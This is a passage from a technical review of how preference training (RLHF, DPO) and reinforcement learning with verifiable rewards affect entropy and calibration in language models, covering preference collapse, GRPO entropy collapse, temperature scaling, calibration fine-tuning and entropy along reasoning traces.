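Even an unbiased reward model doesn't remove the starting model's influence. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show this in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* for cases where people disagree about two responses. When the KL penalty's weight b is 1, the trained model's probability for each response is proportional to the starting model's probability times the share of people who prefer that response. Suppose the starting model favours the first response by 90 to 10, but 60% of people prefer the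 second. The trained model still gives the first response 86% of their combined probability. If the starting model is close to 100 to 0, people's preferences have almost no effect, which the researchers call preference collapse.

They found that such lopsided starting preferences were common in Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B, possibly because a longer response has a much lower total probability than a shorter one. They replaced the penalty for leaving the starting model with a bonus for entropy, which makes each response's probability proportional to exp(r(y)), where r(y) is its reward. OPT produced nonsense when they applied this to every string, so they restricted it to responses that were plausible under the starting model. The divergence between Llama 2 7B's preferences and the reward model's then fell from 2.23 to 1.57. This brings a model closer to the spread of human opinion, but it doesn't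 test calibration, because a response that 51% of people prefer doesn't have a 51% chance of being true.

Reward models can also favour confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) appended a random confidence score, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), to existing responses and compared the rewards. The reward models they tested consistently gave higher rewards to the version with the higher score, whether the response was good or bad. This could explain why, on a set of common-sense questions, models mostly stated high confidence after RLHF or DPO but gave a wider range of scores before it.

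*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a related pattern in a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements expressing certainty 0.82, and statements expressing doubt −1.86. Doubt lowered the score most, but emphatic certainty also scored below plain wording.

Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good responses and low stated confidence on bad ones. Llama 3 8B trained with this reward model had an expected calibration error for stated confidence on GSM8K 6.44 percentage points lower than after ordinary RLHF, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. This result concerns the confidence a model expresses in words. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model may stop writing "I think" without changing the probabilities it gives to Canberra and Sydney, so a reward model's bias toward confident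 wording explains assertive text better than it explains low answer entropy.

### How DPO widens margins

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, uses the formula for π\* in reverse. If a trained model is the best distribution for some reward, that reward must be b log(π(y) / p(y)) plus a constant. DPO therefore adjusts the model directly, so that this implied reward is higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one. For a pair of responses with a gap of g between their implied rewards, the loss is

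−log( 1 / (1 + exp(−g)) )

Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two responses. The average loss is lowest when g is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. If b is 0.1 and the starting model gave both responses the same probability, the trained model should give the first one about 4,800 times the probability of the second, which turns a moderate human preference into a nearly certain choice between the two.

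If the data contain only one judgement of each pair, the recorded preference is 100%, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that the ideal gap is then infinite, however strong the penalty is. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes an alternative, identity policy optimisation, whose loss rises again if the gap becomes too wide.

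Widening the margin between the preferred and rejected responses doesn't necessarily lower entropy over all responses. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO sometimes lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, with the rejected one falling further. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the pair.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* links these training methods to overconfidence on exam questions. It proposes that a model trained to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses also puts nearly all of it on one option in a multiple-choice question, whether or not that option is right. The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers measured an ECE of 0.14 to 0.20 in four models trained with RLHF or DPO, but they chose these models partly for their poor calibration. They also found that the official Llama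 3.1 8B was fairly well calibrated on their questions. Preference collapse is a plausible explanation for overconfidence where it occurs, but tuned models are not all equally overconfident.

### Raising the temperature

If preference training acts like a lower temperature, raising the temperature should undo the effect. This largely worked for the RLHF model that Kadavath and colleagues tested, but they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature could not correct.

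The three-answer example shows how this could happen. Training raised the first answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.92. A temperature of about 2.9 brings it back to 0.60, but the other two probabilities become 0.24 and 0.16 instead of the original 0.30 and 0.10. The entropy becomes 1.36 bits, slightly above the original 1.30. A single temperature can restore the whole distribution only if training changed all the probabilities the way a temperature would, and here the reward raised only the first answer's probability.

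A temperature also can't correct an answer. Applied to a fixed distribution over answers, it changes each probability to

p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(y′)^(1/T)

Changing the temperature preserves the ranking of answers because it raises all their probabilities to the same positive power and then normalizes them. The top answer therefore stays the same at every temperature, and a system that always picks it is equally accurate. If a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.97 and Canberra 0.03 as the capital of Australia, a high temperature can bring Sydney close to 0.5, but never below Canberra.

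A single temperature also cannot separate reliable answers from unreliable ones with the same probabilities. Suppose a model always gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 and the alternative 0.1. It answers equal numbers of history and law questions, and is right on 90% of the history questions and 30% of the law questions, so its overall accuracy is 60%. A temperature of about 5.4 lowers every confidence to 0.6, which makes the overall ECE zero. But the model is now underconfident by 30 points in history and overconfident by 30 points in law.

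In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predict a separate temperature for each token from the model's internal features, since RLHF can distort calibration by different amounts in different places. They report that this improves calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. In the example above, such a method could give law questions a higher temperature than history questions. But it can't change which token is most likely at a given position, even if that token is wrong.

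Raising the temperature while a model writes a long response changes which reasoning steps it samples, so the most common final answer can also change, for better or worse. It also doesn't correct overconfident wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models still preferred expressions of certainty to expressions of doubt at the highest temperature available.

### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

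Changing what the model predicts requires further training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* tests a method called calibration-aware fine-tuning. Its basic form trains a finished model on multiple-choice questions by minimising −log of the probability given to the right option. This objective is log loss, which Nakkiran and colleagues argue tends to produce calibrated base models.

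The researchers trained four models on 3,000 questions from MMLU and two other collections. They then tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same collections and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a science exam they had left out of the training. The table gives the ECE for the chosen option.

| Model | Same collections: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
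|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning reduced calibration error in every case and raised accuracy by one to four percentage points on the datasets used in training. Temperature scaling did slightly better than fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge for Llama and Vicuna. It also did better for all four models on the training datasets when expected calibration error (ECE) was calculated over every answer option instead of only the chosen one. Whether fine-tuning is the better method therefore depends on the model and the measure of calibration.

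A second version also trains the model to predict the text of the questions and adds a term that penalises calibration error directly. It raised Llama's accuracy on the familiar collections from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.024 for the basic method. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%, so most of the gain was specific to the collections in the training data.

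The calibration term is not useful on its own, because a model trained with only that term drifted towards random guessing, which gave an ECE near zero but an accuracy of 25%.

Fine-tuning needs labelled questions and access to the model's weights. The researchers tested it only on multiple-choice questions, so it is uncertain whether the improvement would extend to the answer entropy of free text. The fine-tuning did not noticeably harm the results of the earlier preference training. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the fine-tuned models' responses won against those of the original models 46% to 62% of the time.

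### Why entropy collapses in RLVR

In RLVR, an automatic check replaces the reward model, so a fall in entropy can't be explained by annotators' taste for familiar or confident text, but it can be explained by the objective. Suppose the calibrated model from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, is trained with a perfect check that gives a reward of 1 to the right answer. If the network can't distinguish the questions, the average rewards for the three answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With b = 0.5, the best distribution is about 0.75, 0.21 and 0.05. The top answer is still right 60% of the time, so the model is now overconfident by 15 points even though the check made no mistakes.

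If the network could tell all the questions apart, it would learn to favour the right answer to each one. Its accuracy would then be 100%, but the same formula would give an average confidence of 0.82, so the model would be underconfident. The check therefore produces overconfidence where a model has learned to commit to an answer without learning which answer is right. This can easily happen on problems unlike those in its training.

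Some RLVR recipes drop the penalty for diverging from the starting model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) points out that nothing in the objective then protects diversity. A model that puts all its probability on one right response earns the same reward as a model that divides it among ten. The objective therefore allows total collapse but doesn't require it, and how far entropy falls depends on the training process. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that every optimal model puts all its probability on a single right response, but its proof shows only that such a model is optimal.

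The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several responses to a problem and gives each one an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one. If six of eight responses are right, each right response has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

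Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, use an approximate formula for how each of these changes affects token entropy. What matters is the sign of

advantage × (entropy − surprisal)

where a positive value means that the update lowers entropy. In the three-answer example, the entropy is 1.30 bits and the surprisals are 0.74, 1.74 and 3.32 bits. Rewarding the first answer lowers entropy, while rewarding either of the others raises it. A model samples probable tokens most often, so most of the tokens that training rewards are ones whose surprisal is below the entropy.

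When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, its average token entropy dropped sharply from about 0.25 within the first 50 steps, then settled near zero. During those early steps, updates that lowered entropy far outweighed those that raised it.

### How overconfidence follows the collapse

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and varied several settings separately. One was the clipping threshold, which sets how much a token's probability can change before the algorithm stops adjusting it. With the default limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.8 to 0.96, but one that starts at 0.01 can reach only 0.012. Raising the upper limit to 28% let improbable tokens gain more probability, and entropy rose during training instead of collapsing.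 Widening the lower limit to 28% let improbable tokens lose more probability and made the collapse worse.

Increasing the number of model updates per batch of responses from one to four sped up the entropy collapse under the default limits, but sped up the rise in entropy under the higher upper limit. Less varied training problems mostly led to lower entropy. Training only on tokens with positive or zero advantages caused the most severe collapse, which supports the explanation that rewarding already probable tokens causes the collapse.

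To study overconfidence, they added a term to the objective that rewarded or penalized entropy, with a coefficient of −0.001, 0, 0.001 or 0.002, and compared the average log probability per token in right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses usually had higher probabilities than wrong ones. Ordinary GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. Penalizing entropy strengthened both effects and rewarding it weakened them, so overconfidence increased with the degree of entropy collapse.

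The researchers changed the entropy term deliberately, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation between finished models. But they call the result miscalibration without comparing confidence with accuracy. The model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20% to about 44% during training, so a calibrated model should also have become more confident. The narrower gap suggests that the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones less well, but it doesn't necessarily lower the AUROC.

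Ma and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was therefore already very overconfident before this training, and became more so.

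Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to predict the probability of events with random outcomes, and their reward was the log of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. This reward is highest, on average, when the probabilities are accurate. Models trained with the algorithms PPO and RLOO became well calibrated, but those trained with GRPO became highly overconfident. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* traces the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. The details of the algorithm, as well as the reward, can therefore damage calibration.

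### Controlling entropy during training

Most methods for preventing collapse aim to help the model explore more solutions, not to calibrate it. The table gives some of Jin and colleagues' results, averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy is the share of 64 attempts that were right, and the last column is the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Training | Token entropy (nats) | Accuracy | Solved at least once |
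|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.366 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Upper clipping limit raised | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower clipping limit widened | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Only advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Only advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
| Entropy bonus when entropy falls below its starting value | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
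| Weight of positive advantages adjusted to keep entropy near 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

Entropy varied about sixtyfold among the trained models, while accuracy stayed between 42% and 46%. A model can therefore learn to solve these problems without losing its entropy. Over repeated attempts, the models with the lowest entropy tended to solve fewer of the problems at least once, which suggests that they had lost some alternative solutions.

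*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) explains why total entropy is a poor target. Entropy may fall because the model has stopped making certain errors, dropped redundant wording, or lost valid ways to solve the problem. Higher entropy can likewise preserve good alternatives or only bad ones. The paper concludes that higher entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for better results from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

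More selective methods change particular updates. Xu and colleagues multiply the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, and recalculate λ for each batch so that the increases and decreases cancel out. If the updates would lower entropy by 3 units in total and raise it by 1, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. This kept entropy more stable than the alternatives they tested and gave the best results on six mathematics benchmarks. But the method holds entropy near its current level whether or not that level matches the model's accuracy.

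Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Know*, also take correctness into account. They estimate each response's uncertainty by its average surprisal and weight the response by the group's mean uncertainty divided by its own. The weight is kept at 1 or above for right responses and at 1 or below for wrong ones. If the group's mean is 0.2, a right response at 0.1 gets a weight of about 2, if the upper limit allows it, while a wrong response at 0.4 gets 0.5. Confident errors therefore get the full penalty and uncertain ones a smaller penalty, so the model can keep exploring on hard problems.

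Zhao and colleagues call this entropy calibration and report that it improves reasoning performance. Its effect on calibration in the sense used here is uncertain, because it also strengthens the updates for confident right answers, and those updates tend to lower entropy.

Adding a calibration term to the reward can also conflict with training for accuracy. Ma and colleagues prove that when a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its correct responses, a small step towards accuracy worsens calibration, because raising the probability of correct responses also raises average confidence, which is already too high. In their tests on the AIME problems, two methods that combined both aims in one objective reduced the calibration error but lost accuracy compared with GRPO. Their own method has the model write a confidence figure after its reasoning, and trains the reasoning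 and the figure separately. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it reached about the same accuracy as GRPO and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model. That ECE measures the calibration of the model's stated confidence, not of the token probabilities used to calculate entropy.

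## Does entropy track correctness while a model reasons?

Many instruction-tuned models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Each step can make some final answers more probable and others less, so entropy changes within a single response. Some researchers end a trace once entropy stops falling because they assume the model has found its best answer by then. When tuned models solve school mathematics problems, the right answer usually becomes more probable as entropy falls. This link is weaker or reversed in many base models and on harder problems, and it depends on which kind of entropy researchers measure.

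### Answer entropy partway through a trace

Researchers can measure answer entropy during reasoning in three steps:

1. Have the model write one trace, and mark checkpoints in it, for example every 16 tokens.
2. At each checkpoint, give the model the question and the trace up to that point (the prefix), and sample several completions. Each completion continues the reasoning in its own way and ends in a final answer.
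3. Calculate the entropy of these final answers.

If 12 of 16 completions from one checkpoint end in the answer 18 and the other four end in 12, the entropy of the answers is 0.81 bits. If all 16 completions from the next checkpoint end in 18, the entropy is zero. Measuring this takes a lot of compute, since a trace of 240 tokens has 16 checkpoints, counting the one before the first token, and needs 256 completions.

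The completions also have to be independent. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) used a decoding method that copies promising partial responses and drops others, which left many of the finished responses with the same beginning. Answer entropy over these responses had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.72, compared with 0.78 to 0.81 for the total log probability of a response.

Answer entropy tends to fall along a reasoning trace even if the model is bad at the task. The answer distribution at one checkpoint is the average of the possible distributions at the next, weighted by how likely the model is to write the steps that lead to them. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies, so entropy should, on average, stay the same or fall. If a model picked a random answer in its first sentence and stuck to it, its answer entropy would fall steeply.

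### Tokens where the reasoning branches

Token entropy can be high in the middle of a successful solution. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected more than a million tokens that Qwen3 8B generated while solving AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and 20% were above 0.672, which is about the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which start a new step or change the direction of the reasoning. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems" were also common where entropy was high.

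High entropy at such a branching point need not mean uncertainty about the final answer, because "thus" and "however" may both lead to 18, just as different wordings can express one answer. A few words earlier, the next token can be almost certain while the final answers are still evenly split.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the branching matters by changing the temperature at only some tokens. Lowering it only at tokens with an entropy above 0.672 reduced the model's AIME scores much more than lowering it only at the rest. They also trained the model with RLVR, updating it on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. For Qwen3 32B, this raised scores by 7.71 points on the 2024 AIME and 11.04 on the 2025 AIME compared with training on all tokens. Treating every high-entropy token as a problem to remove would therefore probably make the reasoning worse.

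Token entropy still helps find errors when averaged over a whole trace. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, *REWIND* (2026) reports an average of 0.177 in correct responses and 0.371 in incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.746. The highest token entropy in a response had an AUROC of 0.677, which would make sense if good solutions also contain sharp branching points. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* found an AUROC of 0.699 for average token entropy with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems. Scores based on Rényi entropy, a family of measures that includes Shannon's, reached 0.806 to 0.850.

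### The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption

Entropy has no built-in link to the truth, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues propose a condition under which it tracks correctness, the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption (SIA). It holds if the steps that lower answer entropy also make the right answer more probable on average. With pₖ(a\*) as the probability of the right answer after step k, the condition is

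E[ log pₖ(a\*) − log pₖ₋₁(a\*) | entropy falls at step k ] > 0

where E[ ] is the average over the steps that the model might write.

If this condition doesn't hold, a model can become more certain without becoming more correct. The table shows two hypothetical traces for a problem with two possible answers. The model settles on the right answer in one trace and the wrong answer in the other.

| | Start | Middle | End |
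|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, good trace | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the right answer, bad trace | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Answer entropy, both traces | 1 bit | 0.88 bits | 0.47 bits |

The entropies are identical at every point.

The proof that certainty can grow without correctness uses a similar case. A model starts at 0.5 and is equally likely to write a step that raises the right answer's probability to 0.9 or one that lowers it to 0.1. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 whichever step it writes. But the average change in the log probability of the right answer is

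½ log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + ½ log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ −0.74 bits

so the assumption fails even though entropy is certain to fall.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that training makes the assumption plausible but doesn't guarantee it. The solutions people write usually narrow down the answer as they go on, and a model that learns to predict such text should learn the same pattern. But pretraining alone may teach it only that reasoning leads to some answer, whether or not it is correct. Supervised training on worked solutions with correct answers teaches the model to link this narrowing with correct answers.

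### Sixteen models and four datasets

The assumption is hard to test, so the researchers measured a consequence of it. For each trace, they calculated the correlation across checkpoints between answer entropy and the surprisal of the right answer. This alignment coefficient is positive if the right answer becomes more probable as entropy falls, and negative if it becomes less probable. It is about 0.92 for the good trace in the table above and −0.99 for the bad one.

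They tested sixteen models on GSM8K, SVAMP (another set of arithmetic word problems), ARC (science questions) and MATH (competition problems), with 16 completions per checkpoint. On GSM8K, the average coefficient for Llama 3.1 8B was −0.315 in the base model and 0.755 in the tuned version. An earlier version of the study, with eleven models and without MATH, includes these results for smaller pairs:

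| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | SVAMP, base | SVAMP, tuned | ARC, base | ARC, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.682 | 0.744 | 0.603 | 0.835 | 0.344 | 0.666 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.530 | 0.522 | 0.169 | 0.462 | −0.208 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.361 | 0.576 | 0.424 | 0.399 | −0.366 | 0.545 |

The coefficient rose with tuning in eight of the nine comparisons. Shuffling the tokens in each prefix lowered the coefficient for the tuned Qwen model on GSM8K from 0.744 to −0.005, so the result depends on the order of the text and isn't simply due to prefixes getting longer.

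The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. In the earlier version, the coefficient for Olmo 3 7B Think on GSM8K was 0.964 after supervised training and 0.885 after reinforcement learning. It was also lower after reinforcement learning on SVAMP and ARC. These results conflict with that version's claim that models trained with reinforcement learning approach perfect alignment.

On MATH, the coefficient was weak or negative for many of the smaller models. It was lowest, at −0.77, for a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, a small model trained to imitate R1's reasoning. The same model's coefficient on GSM8K was 0.795.

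Differences in accuracy may explain part of this pattern. Any step that strengthens a model's leading answer lowers entropy. If that answer is right, the step also makes the right answer more probable and the coefficient is positive, but if it is wrong, the coefficient is negative. A model that gets more answers right will therefore tend to have a higher average coefficient, even if tuning changed nothing else about how it reasons. This would also explain why larger models generally scored higher, and why many small models did badly on the hardest problems.

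### Prompts and length limits

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues don't say how they prompted the base models, which could affect the comparison because prompt format alone can change results greatly. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, found that the tuned Qwen2.5 7B solved about 63% of GSM8K problems with its chat template but only about 38% with plain text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 24.2% on five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen's template and 7.9% with one modelled on DeepSeek R1's.

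The same paper found that Qwen2.5 base models respond like chat models even without a template, possibly because their training data included questions followed by answers. This may be why the base version of Qwen2.5 3B already had a high coefficient on GSM8K, while the base versions of Gemma and Llama had negative coefficients.

A poor prompt can lower the coefficient directly. The researchers grouped all responses without a readable answer into a "null" category and counted it as one more possible answer. If a base model rambles without answering, most of its completions fall into this category, and entropy is low even though the model hasn't settled on an answer. The base models might have done better with a few worked examples in the prompt, so the benefit of tuning could be smaller than measured.

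A controlled experiment gives better evidence that training matters. The researchers trained the base version of Gemma 2 2B on worked solutions to GSM8K problems and measured the coefficient every 25 steps on problems outside the training set. The coefficient was negative early in training, then rose steadily and stayed positive. Only the amount of training differed between measurements. But the training also taught the model to give its answer in a fixed format and then stop, which would by itself reduce the number of null answers.

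The null category may also explain the result for the distilled R1 model. Responses had a 600-token limit, but reasoning models often need thousands of tokens for a competition problem. If 14 of 16 completions hit the limit before giving an answer and the other two are correct, the entropy is only 0.54 bits. The coefficient of −0.77 may therefore reflect unfinished responses more than confident errors.

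### Steady falls and repeatable answers

Whether entropy falls steadily may predict correctness better than how much it falls overall. Zhao had the tuned Qwen2.5 7B write one trace for each of 300 GSM8K problems and sampled five completions after every step. When answer entropy never rose from one step to the next, the final answer was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the other traces. The total drop didn't predict correctness. It was slightly larger in wrong traces (0.68 nats) than in correct ones (0.59), because some wrong traces converged quickly on a wrong answer.

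On the full set of 1,319 GSM8K problems, traces without a rise in entropy were right 93.2% of the time and the others 81.7%, a smaller gap than on the original 300 problems. The model's overall accuracy was also much higher, at about 90% compared with 63% on the 300. Chance can't explain such a large difference, so the two runs probably differed in some other way. On MATH500, traces without a rise were right 63.7% of the time and the others 30.4%, but only 27% of traces had no rise. In the 300-problem test, 69 of the 221 traces without a rise still ended in a wrong answer.

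*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) compared traces that different models wrote for the same question. Even when their entropies followed nearly the same course, the traces could differ in which answer was most probable and in whether the right answer ever was. Some wrong traces never favoured the right answer, while others favoured it at first and then switched to a different one. Tuned models usually settled on an answer earlier than base models and changed their leading answer less often. They were also more accurate, but a model can still settle early on a wrong answer.

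Mid-trace sampling can also test whether an answer recurs. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut traces off partway and had the model write the rest again. Correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones, and across five reasoning models and four benchmarks, recurrence was the best predictor of correctness in most cases. It fails when a model keeps reaching the same wrong answer. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) sampled 64 continuations from fixed points in traces by Qwen3 base models and calls this pattern "confident failure". Where entropy was high, by contrast, successes were harder to repeat, but failed traces still had other possible continuations.

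### Why alignment can improve while calibration worsens

Tuning usually worsens a model's calibration, yet it raised the alignment coefficient in most of these tests. Both can happen because the coefficient measures whether two quantities move together within a trace, while calibration compares the level of confidence with accuracy across many questions.

Suppose a base model and its tuned version each answer 100 questions with two options, and every trace starts with both options at 0.5. The base model always ends with a probability of 0.6 for one option, and that option is right on 60 questions. The tuned model always ends at 0.95 and is right on 75. If we measure only the start and end of each trace, the coefficient is 1 when the model moves towards the right answer and −1 when it moves towards the wrong one. The tuned model has the higher average, 0.5 compared with 0.2, even though it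 is overconfident by 20 percentage points and the base model is perfectly calibrated.

A correlation doesn't depend on the size of the changes, so the base model's small drop in entropy, from 1 bit to 0.97, counts as much as the tuned model's drop to 0.29. The coefficient therefore can't show that the tuned model has become too certain.

Zhao reports that calibration also worsens within a trace, with the expected calibration error rising from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. This rise probably has more to do with which problems reach the eighth step than with the model's confidence. The confidence score, which Zhao derived from token probabilities, was between 0.802 and 0.818 for every problem at the first step and stayed nearly constant after that, so the error depends mostly on accuracy. Only problems that need many steps have an eighth step. If those problems are harder,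 accuracy is lower and the error rises without any change in confidence.

### A reversal in vision-language models

When a model reasons about images, the entropy of its answer can be lower when it is wrong. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on two sets of mostly yes-or-no questions. POPE asks whether a photograph contains a particular object, and HallusionBench covers visual illusions, edited images and charts. The paper used answer entropy to detect false positives, where the model answers "yes" and the right answer is "no". The AUROC was 0.392 on POPE, which is worse than chance (0.5), and 0.726 on HallusionBench.

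The "answer entropy" in this study is the average token entropy of the final answer after a single reasoning trace, so it doesn't measure how often other traces would lead to a different answer. If 60% of a model's possible traces end in a firm "yes" and 40% in a firm "no", the entropy of the answer is 0.97 bits before a trace is sampled, but the token entropy after any one trace is close to zero because that trace has already settled the answer.

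The result on POPE was worse than chance because the model was more confident when it said "yes" than when it said "no", whether or not it was right. Suppose every "yes" has an entropy of 0.05 bits and every "no" has 0.10. Entropy then ranks a false positive as equally likely to be wrong as a correct "yes", and less likely to be wrong than any "no". If half of the other answers are "yes", the AUROC for detecting false positives is 0.25, even though entropy can't distinguish wrong "yes" answers from correct ones.

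Singal removed this bias by comparing false positives only with correct "yes" answers. The AUROC on POPE rose to 0.492, which is about chance. On HallusionBench it was 0.662, so entropy was somewhat informative there. Singal attributes this to HallusionBench's harder questions, which more often leave the model with some uncertainty about the answer after it reasons.

In the same comparison on POPE, the version that answers without reasoning had an AUROC of 0.899. Singal concludes that reasoning destroyed the signal, but the two versions were also trained differently and produced only 34 and 51 false positives. Another reasoning model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, had an AUROC of 0.716, so reasoning doesn't always have this effect.

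The entropy of the reasoning worked better for the Qwen model. Among "yes" answers, the average token entropy of the trace had an AUROC of 0.647 on POPE and 0.764 on HallusionBench. It still missed confident errors, since 11 of the 34 false positives on POPE came from traces with lower entropy than the typical correct "yes". High entropy isn't always a bad sign in such models, as *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) found that successful reasoning about images was associated with sustained uncertainty. On AIME problems, however, *ERR+* (2026) found that token entropy fell more sharply in correct traces than in wrong ones.

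Text-only models can also show the opposite of Singal's result. In distilled R1 models, Zhao and colleagues found that the entropy of the answer separated right from wrong responses better than the entropy of the reasoning. This may be because these models usually write out a full solution after their reasoning, which has many more tokens where uncertainty can appear than a one-word "yes" or "no".

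## Can a model report or control its own entropy?

A user who can't see a model's token probabilities can still ask how confident it is. The model generates its reply, such as "90%" or "fairly sure", by sampling tokens, as it does for any other text. This stated confidence may not match the distribution from which the model sampled its answer.

A model's stated confidence can accurately describe its output distribution or accurately estimate how often its answer is right. One number can do both only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. Suppose an overconfident model gives its top answer a probability of 0.95 on questions where that answer is right 70% of the time. "95%" would correctly describe the output distribution, while "70%" would be a calibrated estimate of correctness.

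### Stated confidence in early chat models

The best-known early study, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), looked at correctness. It tested five RLHF models on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Most of these models did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of the most common answer as the model's probability. They compared this with the confidence the models stated when asked for four guesses and a probability for each. The table gives the ECE.

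| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.451 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.445 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.432 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.409 | 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.069 | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.405 | 0.231 |

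Stated confidence was better calibrated in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Much of the gain came from making the models list alternatives. When they gave a single guess, calibration error on SciQ fell only slightly for GPT-3.5, from 0.256 to 0.234, and rose for both Claude models.

Better-calibrated confidence scores weren't always better at ranking answers. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the remaining answers were as they discarded the least confident ones. On TriviaQA, Llama 2 scored 0.865 on this measure with sampled probabilities and 0.816 with stated confidence, although its stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy.

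These results also suggest that the models weren't simply reporting their output distributions. If they were, their stated probabilities would be as overconfident as the sampled ones.

### Thirty models compared

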